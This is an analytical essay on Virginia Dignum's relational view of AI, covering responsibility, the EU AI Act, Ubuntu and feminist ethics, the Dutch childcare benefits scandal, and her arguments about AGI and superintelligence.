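# Virginia Dignum's "Relational Artificial Intelligence" and the social embedding of AI

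## AI as a system of people and institutions

Virginia Dignum's position paper *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proposes studying and designing AI through its relations with people, institutions and power. It opposes the usual textbook picture, in which an AI system is an individual that reasons its way to the best action. The first half of the paper covers what AI is, who is responsible for its effects and what the law should regulate, and the second half argues against the textbook picture.

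### Dignum and the origin of the paper

Dignum is a Portuguese-born computer scientist whose first job, in 1986, was to develop an AI system for planning subsidised housing in Lisbon. The system once proposed giving a family a house where other people already lived. According to the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's *Leading the way for ethical AI*, this taught her that an AI system is only as good as its data. The World Economic Forum's *Virginia Dignum* says she worked for more than twelve years in consultancy and system development, partly on expert systems (programs that apply knowledge taken from human specialists), before she gained a doctorate at Utrecht in 2004. Her thesis modelled organisations whose members are software agents. This subject requires a researcher to ask who may do what, and on whose behalf, before asking how clever any one member is. In 2018 she took up a chair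 at Umeå University in Sweden. According to the university's *New professor with focus on ethical and societal impact of AI* (2018), she was by then also one of 52 members of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. Her book *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* was published in 2019. TU Wien's *Virginia Dignum* also lists a seat on the UN's advisory body on AI, work for UNESCO and the OECD, and the chair of the technology policy council of the ACM, the largest international association of computing professionals.

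The 2022 paper, posted on the preprint server arXiv, extends a chapter Dignum wrote for the book *Responsible AI in Africa*. This origin explains why an argument about computer science relies on Ubuntu, a family of African ethical ideas in which a person's identity and dignity depend on relations with others. The longer version also draws on feminist theory. It contains no experiments or new data, so its claims rest on argument and the work it cites.

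Dignum notes that governments, professional bodies, companies and non-governmental organisations had already issued over 600 policy recommendations, guidelines and strategies on AI. A 2019 study by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena found that AI ethics guidelines were converging on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (doing no harm), responsibility, and privacy. This agreement is limited, because the documents differ widely in how they interpret the principles and put them into practice.

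The other figures come from a study that Dignum co-wrote on the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which are divided into 169 targets. *Opportunities and challenges of AI to achieve the Sustainable Development Goals*, a summary by the study's authors, gives 134 targets that AI may help and 59 that it may hinder. These add up to 193, so at least 24 targets must be in both groups. This fits Dignum's case, because if the same technology can help or hinder the same target, something besides the technology must determine which it does. However, the numbers are judgments that a group of experts reached by consensus, and they don't measure how large any of the effects would be.

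### Not intelligent, not magic, not the algorithm

Dignum thinks rules for AI risk becoming void if the people who write them misunderstand what they are regulating. She blames this misunderstanding on two popular stories. In one, AI is the obvious next step in digitisation, and nothing needs to change. In the other, it is a kind of magic, an all-knowing entity that will solve every problem or destroy the world. Both leave the public with nothing to do. She repeated this point in a 2026 interview with the Carnegie Council, where she said people commonly treat AI like the weather, checking the forecast and deciding whether to take an umbrella. But people build AI, she said, so they have options, including not building it.

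Dignum's claim that AI is not intelligent starts from a definition she attributes to John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence": the study and design of intelligent agents. "Intelligent" here means only that computers perform tasks that people associate with intelligent beings. Much of AI now does this by machine learning. The software finds regularities in a large number of examples, typically a few million, and uses them to interpret new data. Dignum doubts that this kind of correlation can amount to intelligence. Psychologists have no single accepted definition of intelligence, and many include, alongside analysis, creative and practical abilities that depend heavily on a person's culture and circumstances. She allowed that AI might approach the analytical part for some simple tasks, but considered it far from the rest. A system could correctly identify cats in videos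 or cancer cells in scans without any idea of what either is.

Her argument that AI lacks intelligence is her weakest. If nobody can define intelligence, it is hard to justify saying that AI lacks it, and her description of AI as automating "simple, lesser" tasks fits the systems of 2022 much better than those of 2026. But little else she argues depends on this claim. When a bank's software rejects a loan application, the question of who is responsible for the decision is the same whether or not the software understands what a loan is.

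When Dignum writes that "AI is not magic", she means that it depends on materials and labour. She draws on Kate Crawford's book *The Atlas of AI* (2021), which starts at the mines that supply the materials for the hardware. Crawford then describes warehouses where labourers serve automated machinery, which reminds Dignum of Chaplin's *Modern Times*, and "farms" where low-paid workers label data by hand, marking what each picture or sentence contains so that a machine-learning system has examples to learn from. Dignum concludes that the autonomy of such systems is partly an illusion, since they run only while enough people classify, collect and maintain things for them. She also adopts Crawford's broader conclusion that AI is not a neutral or universal technique but belongs to the political and economic world of those who build, use and mostly control it.

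That larger conclusion depends on labelling, because the categories used to label data directly shape what the system later produces. If an employer tells its labellers what counts as "offensive", a filter trained on their work will apply that employer's idea of offence to everyone. The mines alone would not establish the conclusion, since cars and refrigerators also need mines and badly paid labour.

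In "AI is not the algorithm", Dignum compares an algorithm to a recipe. An algorithm is a set of precise rules for reaching a certain result, and people follow one whenever they multiply two numbers or bake an apple pie. But a pie depends as much on the baker's skill and choice of ingredients as on the recipe. Similarly, the behaviour of an AI system depends largely on its data and on the choices of those who developed, trained and selected the algorithm. Dignum says that, just as a baker can choose organic apples, developers can choose data that respects fairness and privacy, and customers can demand the same of their suppliers.

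The Lisbon housing system shows what Dignum means, because even with sound rules it will assign an occupied house if the records list it as empty. The comparison with baking fits machine learning less well. A baker knows roughly what sour apples do to a pie, but the developer of a large trained model often cannot trace a given behaviour to any particular part of the data. At the end of the paper, Dignum complains that the pursuit of performance has led to "opaque black boxes". Good data is still worth choosing, but the choice gives the developer less control than a baker has over a pie.

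### A socio-technical system

Dignum describes AI as a socio-technical system, meaning a technology together with the people, organisations and rules that make it work and that it changes in turn. She accepts that AI systems automate decisions, adapt to their surroundings and interact with other agents, but writes that AI is "mostly about the structures of power, participation and access to technology". Those structures determine who can influence which decisions a machine will take, which data, knowledge and resources it learns from, and on what terms those who decide deal with those affected.

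In the Lisbon case, an engineer would look for the faulty record and correct it. An investigator using Dignum's definition would also ask questions that the code cannot answer, such as who decided that a program should help allocate houses, which office kept the records, and what a family could do on finding strangers in its new home.

Dignum's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the written version of a keynote she gave that year, takes the point about data further. Data is always about the past, so a system that relies on it too heavily will repeat the past. Whoever controls data also decides which social problems get attention. Organisations judge what they can solve by the data they have, so "if there is no data, there is no problem".

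This definition is very broad. A railway or a tax office is also a technology bound up with people, rules and power, and Dignum's wording does not distinguish AI from either. She would probably not mind, since she considers the line between AI and older computing blurry and irrelevant. But the definition does not help anyone who wants to know whether AI poses some danger that a railway does not.

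### Who answers for the system

Dignum bases her view of responsibility on this account of AI. People make AI systems for some purpose, and the makers have the power to decide on their use. Holding the machine responsible would excuse those people. In her view, ethical AI instead increases the responsibility of people and organisations, both for the decisions their systems take and for choosing to use AI in that setting in the first place. The "social component" of the system can and should take responsibility, so that society can trust the whole system.

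Dignum matches each technical property of an AI system with a duty for the people in charge of it. They must be transparent about how the system adapts, take responsibility for how much it automates, and be accountable for its results and for the principles that guide its interactions with people.

The argument is strong where it concerns blame. If an organisation could say "the system decided", it could easily escape almost any obligation. Dignum goes further when she calls AI systems tools that are "fully under the control and responsibility of their owners or users". But responsibility doesn't require control. A dog's owner can be liable for a bite without having controlled the dog, and the same could hold for AI, so her view of responsibility survives even if the claim of full control is false, as critics of the tool view argue. Dignum qualifies that claim in the sentence after this quotation,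 where she says that because AI systems may act autonomously and learn, designers have to build in accountability and transparency explicitly. She also expects AI to weigh the values of different groups and explain its reasoning, which is more than people usually expect of a tool.

### Regulating outcomes

If responsibility lies with people and the boundary of "AI" does not matter, the law should address what happens to those affected. Dignum's examples are people who are wrongly identified by a system, who lose access to rights or resources, or who are conditioned to believe or act in a certain way. She writes that this is "simply wrong" whether or not the system is AI. She also wants the law to cover the inputs and working conditions behind a system, including its environmental impact. She urges legislators to check what existing law already covers, because product rules, liability and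 duties of due diligence apply to AI as they do to other computer applications.

Dignum tested the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act against this standard. She approved of its risk-based approach, with stricter rules for more dangerous uses, but complained that the draft did not make clear whether it was regulating a technology or the effects of using it. According to Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the draft defined an AI system as software developed with one or more techniques from a list of machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based methods, and statistical approaches. Dignum foresaw "endless semantic debates" over this definition. A list that includes statistics covers a great deal of ordinary software, and a company that dislikes the rules has an incentive to describe its product as something else.

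She also complained that the draft did not deal explicitly with inclusion, non-discrimination and fairness. In her view, excluding poor data is not enough, because every design involves choices that favour some options over others. Besides cleaner datasets, organisations need procedures for catching unfair results.

Legislators later dropped the list. In the adopted text, which the European Commission's *Article 3* reproduces, an AI system is a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This definition describes behaviour more than method, and it still needs interpretation. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which are not binding, take twelve pages to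 explain what it covers. They exclude ordinary spreadsheets, forecasts that repeat last week's average temperature, and even a chess program that searches ahead using hand-made rules for judging positions, a traditional form of AI. Many years of established use is one sign that a system falls outside the definition.

So Dignum's objection still has some force. The Act may cover a trained model that turns down a family for housing, but it does not cover a program that turns down the same family using rules that officials wrote themselves. Yet Dignum does not discuss a difficulty with her alternative. A harmful outcome becomes apparent only after somebody has suffered it, but a law that requires checks before release has to tell developers in advance whether it applies to them, so it needs some boundary. The Act's duties fit her view better than its definition does, because they depend mainly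 on the risks of particular uses. For that reason, the European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. The exception is general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, for which the legislators looked to capabilities, a starting point Dignum would not choose.

The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in part. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the first prohibitions took effect in February 2025, the chapter on general-purpose models in August 2025, and most other rules in August 2026. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for listed uses and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The amendment also banned systems that generate non-consensual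 intimate images or child sexual abuse material, which the European Commission's *AI Act* lists as the ninth prohibited practice. That ban began to apply this month.

### Standards, assessments, codes and participation

Besides law, Dignum reviews other instruments, such as technical standards, which give an industry a common vocabulary and shared measures of quality. Most are voluntary, but companies often follow them to show due diligence and limit their liability. In 2022 she found the joint AI work of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC "limited and preliminary". She was more hopeful about the engineering association IEEE, where over 700 researchers and practitioners were working on standards for matters such as transparency, children's data and algorithmic bias. Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that meets the EU's official standards is presumed to comply with the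 Act. However, the European bodies that write these standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the European Parliament counted only one published by October 2026. The delay was among the reasons for postponing the Act's high-risk rules.

Developers or users can work through an impact assessment step by step to identify a system's likely effects on privacy, bias, liability and so on. This can reveal better alternatives before a mistake becomes expensive. But no assessment covers every unintended consequence, and a fixed checklist fits poorly with Dignum's approach because she thinks that what counts as adequate transparency depends on how people use the system. An assessment done carelessly adds "yet another bureaucratic burden".

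Professional codes of conduct help with dilemmas that have no correct answer, because a professional can at least account for a choice by referring to the code. One example is the ACM's voluntary code, which had recently been updated. Many companies had also appointed ethics officers or advisory boards, and Dignum mentions recent scandals over bias and the treatment of whistle-blowers as a reason people were demanding clearer structures inside firms. She doesn't mention the obvious weakness of these boards, which is that the company can dissolve them.

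Dignum does not rank these instruments or cite evidence on which of them works. She argues for combining them because the problem is complex, and leaves it to future research and experience to identify the most suitable. Public participation is the instrument closest to her own definition of AI, and also the least developed. She wants development teams that include social scientists and philosophers and that are diverse in gender, ethnicity and culture. For the wider public, her example is *Elements of AI*, a course that began in Finland with the aim of teaching the basics to one per cent of EU citizens. Such a course can help people follow a debate about automation, but it does not give them a vote on which decisions their housing office automates.

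## From rational agents to relational AI

A housing office that automates its allocations must decide how the program will choose. Computer scientists usually build a rational agent, a system that picks the action expected to serve its goals best, given what it believes. In the second half of her paper, Dignum argues that this model is too narrow for systems that work among people.

### How a rational agent chooses

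Suppose the records list a flat as empty. The program can offer it to a family at once or send someone to check first. Its designers score the possible outcomes. Offering an empty flat is worth 10. Offering an occupied one is worth −40, because a family will arrive to find strangers living there. Checking costs 2 in delay, so it yields 8 if the flat is empty and −2 if it isn't. These scores form a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number so that an agent can compare them. The program multiplies each score by its probability and adds up the results. If such records are right 90 per cent of the time, the sums are:

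- Offer at once: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−40) = 5
- Check first: 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7

So the program checks first. If the records were right more than 95 per cent of the time, it would offer the flat at once. The arithmetic does not test whether −40 is a fair figure for what the family goes through.

Dignum treats Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* as the classic statement of the dominant view. The textbook sorts ideas of AI into four categories, according to whether a system aims to think or to act and whether its standard is human or rational. Sileno (2020), in *History of AI current trends prospective trajectories*, calls the human standard descriptive, since it comes from how people behave, and the rational standard prescriptive, since it comes from an ideal. A program that reproduces the mistakes children make in subtraction thinks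 humanly, and a chatbot that passes for a person acts humanly. A theorem prover thinks rationally, and the housing program acts rationally.

Dignum objects that all four cells describe an individual that reasons. She connects this to Descartes's "I think therefore I am" and looks for a conception of AI that starts from society instead.

### What the rational model misses

Dignum acknowledges that the model she criticises is simple, applies to a very broad range of situations, and produces hypotheses about behaviour that evidence can refute and sometimes confirms. She credits it with "generality and predictive power not found in other approaches".

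Dignum objects that the rational-agent model suits tasks with a specific purpose, where all the necessary information is available or easy to get, while much human behaviour comes from split-second decisions, habit, social convention and power. She adds that an artificial agent is mostly unaware of its role in its surroundings and of how its actions change them. Suppose the housing program favours families who reply within a day. Families will learn to accept anything quickly, and next year's data will make them look easy to please.

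This last complaint is too broad, because rational agents can take account of their effects. *Real AI Is Social AI* (Frank Dignum, 2019) lists Markov decision processes and reinforcement learning among the textbook's topics. In a Markov decision process, each action changes the situation the agent faces next, and the agent plans for that change. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns from the results of its own actions. But these agents can account only for effects that the designers put into the model or that show up in the agent's feedback. If the housing program tracks flats and waiting lists but not whether families still dare to refuse an offer, it cannot plan for the loss of that freedom. A system trained once on old records does not plan for its effects at all.

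### Optimising an unknown utility function

Dignum writes that it is impossible to "rationally" optimise utility in realistic settings, because nobody completely knows the utility function or the criteria for optimising. She concludes that rational choice models cannot accurately predict a wide range of human behaviour. The evidence about habit and convention supports her conclusion, but that conclusion is about how people behave, and it doesn't follow that engineers shouldn't build rational agents. For example, the fact that tenants may act from habit is no reason for a program to allocate flats by habit.

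As a claim about design, "impossible" is too strong, because decision theory can treat an unknown utility like any other unknown. Suppose the designers think the utility of sending a family to an occupied flat is either −40 or −10, with equal probability. The average is −25, so offering the flat at once is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−25) = 6.5. Checking is still worth 7, so it remains the better choice.

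The program can calculate what it would gain by asking. If the true figure is −10, offering at once is better than checking and is worth 8. If it is −40, checking is better and is worth 7. A program that learned the answer before choosing could expect 7.5 on average, so the answer is worth up to 0.5. Uncertainty about its goal gives the program a reason to consult people. Engineers also have methods for learning preferences. Chatbot developers, for example, ask people which of two replies is better and fit a scoring rule to their answers.

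Dignum also objects to treating other people only as opponents or obstacles, and wants AI to treat them as partners in a joint endeavour. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, covers cooperation as well as conflict. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road both gain if they both keep left or both keep right, and the theory explains why such a convention lasts once they have one. But it takes the players and their options as given, so it does not explain why these are the players or why one of them has so few options.

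The averaging provides a better argument for Dignum's position. Giving equal weight to −40 and −10 made sense because the designers were unsure of a single true figure. If −40 is the family's estimate and −10 is the housing office's, there may be no hidden fact to discover, and equal weights amount to a decision about whose estimate counts. Learning from choices has a similar problem, because a family that accepts a damp flat when it has nowhere else to go reveals little about what it values. The program can optimise in both cases, but somebody has to decide whose values it optimises, since that can't be settled mathematically.

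### The extended grid

Dignum proposes to enlarge Russell and Norvig's grid. She adds social or collective reasoning to the human-like and rational kinds, and adds change, or reaction, to thinking and acting as a possible result of AI. The figure in Dignum's chapter in *Responsible AI in Africa* (2023) has nine cells, five of them new:

| | Think | Act | Change or react |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human-like** | Think humanly | Act humanly | Enhance human performance |
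| **Rational** | Think rationally | Act rationally | Rational institutions |
| **Social** | Think socially | Act jointly | Social engagement |

Dignum uses "thinking socially" to mean modelling a society's values and norms and how they shape what people think and do. Acting jointly means treating others as contributors to a shared aim. In the last column, the human-like cell stands for AI that enhances human performance instead of replacing it, and the rational cell stands for developing institutions that maximise the effects of rational behaviour. She does not explain what "social engagement" covers.

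The grid gives designers a reason to ask about effects on a community but no method for doing so, and an engineer could not build much from it. Thinking and acting are things a system does, but change is a result of its actions, and "rational institutions" are not a kind of software. The grid also includes no way to represent a norm, to decide whose norms to use when groups disagree, or to test whether one system thinks more socially than another. Dignum's own field, research on software agents that work in organisations, has ways of writing down roles and obligations, which would have been an obvious place to begin. When she announced the idea for a seminar, *Towards a Feminist, Relational, Conception of AI* (2021), she called it a "very initial line of research", and the grid is best read that way.

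### Ubuntu and the dissenting minority

Dignum turns first to Ubuntu for the content of social reasoning. In the chapter, she said she would apply some of its tenets "without trying to describe or fully understand" the philosophy, but she left this caveat out of the longer paper.

Dignum's main philosophical source is Thaddeus Metz's *Ubuntu as a moral theory and human rights in South Africa* (2011). Metz locates human dignity in the capacity for communal relationships, whereas followers of Immanuel Kant locate it in autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself. Communal relationships combine identity and solidarity. People share an identity when they think of themselves as "we" and coordinate towards common ends. They show solidarity when they help each other for the other's sake. Workers and managers may share an identity without solidarity, while an anonymous donor shows solidarity without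 a shared identity. Metz ties dignity to having this capacity rather than using it, so a prisoner in solitary confinement keeps full dignity despite having no communal life.

Other accounts of Ubuntu differ on this point. In Sabelo Mhlambi's account, as summarized in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, a person can lose and regain personhood. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), an article on AI in African medicine, treats Ubuntu as a family of theories that scholars still debate, and warns against taking it as a description of what Africans "really believe". Dignum's references to "deeply-held African ideals" make Ubuntu sound more settled than it is.

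Dignum also borrows a rule for hard cases from Ewuoso and Hall's literature review, *Core aspects of ubuntu* (2019). Under this rule, breaching an ethical principle can be justified if the breach will more likely than not enhance communal relationships. She suggests extending the rule from medicine to AI.

The rule gives a troubling answer when a minority disagrees with its neighbours. Suppose a program removes posts from a town forum where a small group keeps criticising the majority's religious customs, and the quarrels are dividing the town. Deleting the group's posts would breach freedom of expression, but it would probably restore calm and improve relations among everyone else. Under the rule, a 51 per cent chance of that result could be enough to justify deleting them. Dignum also writes that no individual's rights are greater than another's and that everyone should be heard, which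 weighs against deletion, but she does not say which consideration should take priority.

Metz rejects this kind of reasoning. He distinguishes honouring communal relationships from producing as many of them as possible. A doctor who aimed for the largest number might kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save three others, which Metz takes as proof that the aim is wrong. On his account, treating a person harshly is acceptable only when necessary to counter comparable unfriendliness by that person. He adds that forbidding people to express certain ideas impairs their ability to decide whom they associate with and how.

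In *Strange bedfellows* (2013), the philosopher Anthony Oyowe questioned whether an ethic like Metz's, which puts community first, could support individual freedom and human rights. Metz replied in 2014 that he does not weigh freedom against community, because respecting a person's capacity for community already includes leaving that person free from interference. His example is a man's right to have gay sex in private. Metz argues that jailing the man for this would violate his rights, because it would stunt his capacity for friendship and be extremely unfriendly.

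This protects the forum's dissenters as long as criticism doesn't count as unfriendliness. A majority could easily call blasphemy an attack and its own censorship a proportionate defence, so the theory still needs an account of which speech is hostile. More generally, Allais (2022), in *Humanness and Harmony*, questions Metz's attempt to ground human rights in a single value. Even so, Metz's theory protects minorities much better than the borrowed rule, and an engineer who programmed that rule would build something Metz argues against. Ewuoso and Hall themselves called for research into how well their formulation guides action in particular contexts.

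It is also unclear which community a system should serve. *The Ubuntu Way* (2024), an article on health research, calls this Ubuntu's biggest limitation in practice, because "the community" might be local, national or international. The article also reports a feminist concern that appeals to Ubuntu may support a conservative patriarchy that silences others. This concern matters for Dignum because feminist theory is her other main source, and she presents the two as allies.

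### From ethical problems to ethical questions

Feminist epistemology studies how social position and power shape what counts as knowledge and who is believed. Dignum credits Alison Adam with bringing it to AI in *Artificial intelligence and women's knowledge* (1995). Adam shifted attention from what intelligence is to whether people are prepared to accept and use AI systems in their lives. Analysts in this tradition ask whether a system reinforces existing power structures and how well it can represent different social groups.

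Dignum's more recent source is Abeba Birhane's *Algorithmic injustice* (2021), on how machine learning automates and perpetuates historical patterns of discrimination. Birhane argues that removing bias from datasets, or including more people in them, is not enough without a deeper understanding of where a system comes from and how people use it. Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), grounds ideas such as fairness and bias in context and history, and puts relationality ahead of rationality. It also presents Ubuntu as a relational way of life in its own right, not merely a reaction against Western rationalism.

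Dignum takes from this work the idea of relational ethics, which grew out of the feminist ethics of care and holds that the right act can depend on the time, the place and the people involved. She describes it as a move from solving the ethical "problem" to asking the ethical "question". With a fraud detector, for example, someone might begin by asking whether the office using it should score people for fraud at all, and what happens to those with high scores, rather than by looking for the error rate at which it treats two groups fairly.

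That is a useful correction to engineers who accept the task as given, but an office still has to decide who gets the flat. If what is right depends entirely on the situation, a family that is turned down may also struggle to show that officials treated it worse than its neighbours. General rules can be crude, but they let people compare how they were treated.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

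The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which the 2022 paper does not discuss, shows what a relational analysis can add. The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance, and for years it wrongly pursued thousands of them as fraudsters. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that a system that automatically selected risky applications had used whether applicants had Dutch nationality as an indicator of risk. It also found that in May 2018 the tax authority still held records of dual nationality on about 1.4 million people, which it should have deleted years earlier.

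An accuracy audit would check what share of the selected applications contained errors, whether false alarms were more common among non-Dutch applicants, and whether the system worked as well without the nationality indicator. Without these figures, it is hard to show how much harm the indicator did.

But even if the system had passed the audit, selecting only applications with mistakes and treating every nationality alike, many families would still have faced ruin. In December 2020, the month before the government resigned, a parliamentary committee reported that the tax authority took an all-or-nothing approach, under which parents who could not account for a small part of their costs had to repay the whole allowance.

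A relational analysis would therefore examine who decided that a small mistake should cost so much, whether parents could see the evidence against them, and which official had the power to stop a plainly unjust recovery. It would also extend beyond the software, since an audit of the risk scores might never have reached the 232 families whose allowance the authority stopped because it suspected their childminding agency. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of these families in 2017.

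The case supports Dignum's claim that the technology is only part of the system. It gives less support to her claim that AI needs a new philosophical foundation, because the ombudsman and the committee exposed these failings using familiar legal ideas such as proportionality and a fair hearing.

### Other meanings of "relational"

Guest (2026) also takes a relational view of AI. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* defines AI as a relationship between technology and people in which artefacts appear to perform human cognitive labour. An abacus takes over some mental arithmetic, and an alarm clock does the work of the "knocker-upper", who was once paid to wake people. Guest considers such relationships harmful when they displace human cognition, beneficial when they enhance it, and neutral when they replace it. Dignum is more concerned with who controls the technology and who is affected by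 its decisions.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, study pairs, such as a tutor and a student, and the functions such relationships serve: care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. In their example, a chatbot's refusal to discuss a lonely user's personal troubles seems wrong from a mental health app but reasonable from a maths tutor. Designers can therefore compare a system's behaviour with the norms of a particular role, which is more definite guidance than "think socially". Earp and colleagues come closest to Dignum when they call these relationships "layered", because the company providing the chatbot also shapes the exchange.

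The Relate framework, which Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) present in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, is the furthest from Dignum's approach. It concerns moral standing, or whether an AI system can itself deserve moral consideration. Since nobody can verify consciousness in a machine, they propose to base consideration on a system's capacity for relationships and on how people interact with it. They don't claim that current systems are conscious. One of their cases is the companion app Replika. According to a study they cite, users' mental health measurably deteriorated after the company changed the chatbots' personalities. Dignum regards AI systems as tools and holds their makers and users responsible, so she could accept that the company owed its users more care without accepting that anyone owed the chatbots anything.

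## The AI Paradox and the argument about superintelligence

At the end of her 2022 paper, Dignum argues that AI researchers still treat intelligence as a ladder and expect each more intelligent system to solve the problems of the previous one. She compares this with a view that biologists and anthropologists have abandoned. Biologists once pictured evolution as a ladder from "primitive" to "advanced", and anthropologists ranked cultures in the same way, with small decentralised societies at the bottom and states at the top. Both fields now prefer a branching picture. In *The AI Paradox* (2026), Dignum discusses the dispute over AGI, meaning AI that matches the full range of human abilities, and superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds them.

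### Ladders and branches

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop the objection to the ladder in more detail in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are countless possible goals and environments, and nobody has a neutral way to weigh them against each other. Any single score therefore depends on the weights chosen, and other equally reasonable weights could produce a very different ranking.

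They conclude that if there is no ladder, a bizarre mistake doesn't put a system on a low rung, which is awkward for Dignum. An image classifier that takes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but optical illusions show that people have blind spots too, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. The same reasoning counts against enthusiasts, because a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a system is good at much else.

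The branching view therefore offers little reassurance. One species can drive out another without ranking above it overall, if it does better at the things both depend on. Similarly, a machine could take over much of the work people do while remaining worse than a child at some tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also cite the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that anyone who expects AI to become just like us before it becomes superhuman may be caught off guard.

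Dignum developed her ideas further in a fellowship project at the Institute for Human Sciences in Vienna. The project aims to form a new conception of AI based on relational and feminist epistemology, and examines who develops AI, who benefits from it and what kinds of knowledge it incorporates. Her 2025 slides, *AI: Responsibility in a Changing World*, contrast AI agents, which optimise their actions according to set preferences, with people, who are "relational rational". People act in context, pursue goals that seem incompatible and hold inconsistent beliefs.

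In the slides for her Vienna talk the same year, Dignum also claims that large language models (LLMs) cannot think morally or distinguish the possible from the impossible. This is a claim about what machines can do, and it could be false even if everything she says about people and power is true. The book combines both kinds of claim.

### The eight paradoxes

Princeton University Press published *The AI Paradox* on 17 February 2026. Each chapter covers one paradox: the AI paradox of the title, followed by the agreement, intelligence, justice, regulation, power, superintelligence and solution paradoxes. Before publication, Dignum wrote in the blog post *The AI Paradox: Why the future of AI is ours to choose* (2026) that predictions about AI become outdated, whereas paradoxes describe tensions that persist whatever the technology can do.

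Dignum makes most of her relational argument through the power, solution and superintelligence paradoxes. On power, she is concerned that a few actors have disproportionate influence over how people develop, use and discuss AI. The solution paradox is that solving problems with technology often creates more problems. In the blog post, she writes that climate change, inequality and the erosion of democracy are not problems of insufficient intelligence, but of governance, coordination and collective will. This is too sweeping for climate change, because cheaper batteries would make agreement easier, although people would still have to decide who should pay for closing old power stations.

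The opening paradox contrasts humans with machines: the more AI can do, Dignum writes, the more it highlights "the irreplaceable nature of human intelligence". In Umeå University's *Virginia Dignum releases new book* (2026) she puts it more briefly: "AI can replace tasks. It cannot replace being human." Despite her remark about predictions, this paradox implies a prediction that some human abilities will stay out of AI's reach.

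### The superintelligence argument

The writer Ben Tarnoff quotes the book at length in his review for *The Nation*. From Tarnoff (2026), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence Anyway?*, and from Dignum's interview with the Carnegie Council in July 2026, her argument can be set out in three steps:

1. Human intelligence grew out of cooperation, communication and life in groups.
2. The companies pursuing AGI imagine a single machine that does everything by itself and doesn't need people.
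3. The search for AGI therefore mistakes what intelligence is, and "true superintelligence lies in human cooperation".

Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues objected to AI on these grounds before Dignum did. In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), they argued that the dominant vision of AI treats intelligence as autonomous when it is "social and relational". They also thought this vision tended to concentrate power in an engineering elite.

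Dignum compares expecting AI to match or surpass human intelligence to expecting aeroplanes to lay eggs because engineers keep improving how they fly. The comparison is fair if human intelligence includes everything about being a living person. But aeroplanes fly better than birds without laying eggs. Similarly, people who worry about superintelligence usually worry about what a machine could do, and it wouldn't need to resemble a person in every other respect to do it.

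The first step also supports the third less than Dignum suggests. It describes how human intelligence arose, but machines may acquire abilities in another way, just as aeroplanes fly without having evolved. And LLMs are a poor example of intelligence in isolation, because their developers train them on the writing of millions of authors, which gives them much of what human cooperation has produced.

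The second step describes only one of several ideas of AGI. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, which refers to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), defines the term as a system of many smaller intellects whose combined performance vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system in many general domains. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes a way to govern AGI that is spread across many agents. It builds partly on OperA and OMNI, two models of organisations of software agents from Dignum's earlier research. She has spent much of her career on the possibility that machines can work in groups.

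She returned to that subject with Frank Dignum, also at Umeå, in *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025), which argues that "true agency only emerges in relation to others". They write that, compared with the systems in older multi-agent research, current LLM-based agents coordinate only shallowly and lack negotiation, voting, and measures of one another's reliability. On this view, a thousand agents working for one company would be more a workforce than a society. The distinction is reasonable, but the Dignums present these gaps as ones engineers can fill, so their paper gives no reason to think that cooperation will remain a human advantage.

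In the interview, Dignum went further and said that if AGI means a system more intelligent than any one person, then people who collaborate well already form one. By this standard, a well-run company is also a superintelligence, and so is a large enough group of capable machines. The definition doesn't settle whether people should fear such a superintelligence, because that depends on what it does and who can stop it. Dignum added that people and machines together would be more powerful than either alone. That will often be true, but someone who redoes a calculator's multiplications by hand slows the work and occasionally introduces mistakes.

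Her practical proposal, which doesn't depend on the definition, is that workers should have a mix of smaller, specialised models that respect their autonomy and expertise, instead of large general ones. She argues that this would also weaken the technology monopolies, because only they have the infrastructure to train and run the largest models. The Dignums similarly say that calls to a company's model can add up to a few hundred dollars a month, while traditional agent software costs almost nothing to run. But small models would spread power only if they came from suppliers other than the same few companies, and a general model may still be the better buy for an office with many different tasks.

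### Limits that AI has passed

According to Tarnoff, the book says AI struggles with creativity, empathy, moral discernment, complex reasoning and reasoning about how concepts relate. Dignum also writes that LLMs "merely simulate patterns extracted from their training data". Results from autumn 2026 test several of these claims.

On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents, systems that can take actions such as running code, found it in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Finding such a proof requires complex reasoning by any ordinary standard, and the agents did it as a group.

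It is less clear how much of the creativity was theirs. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

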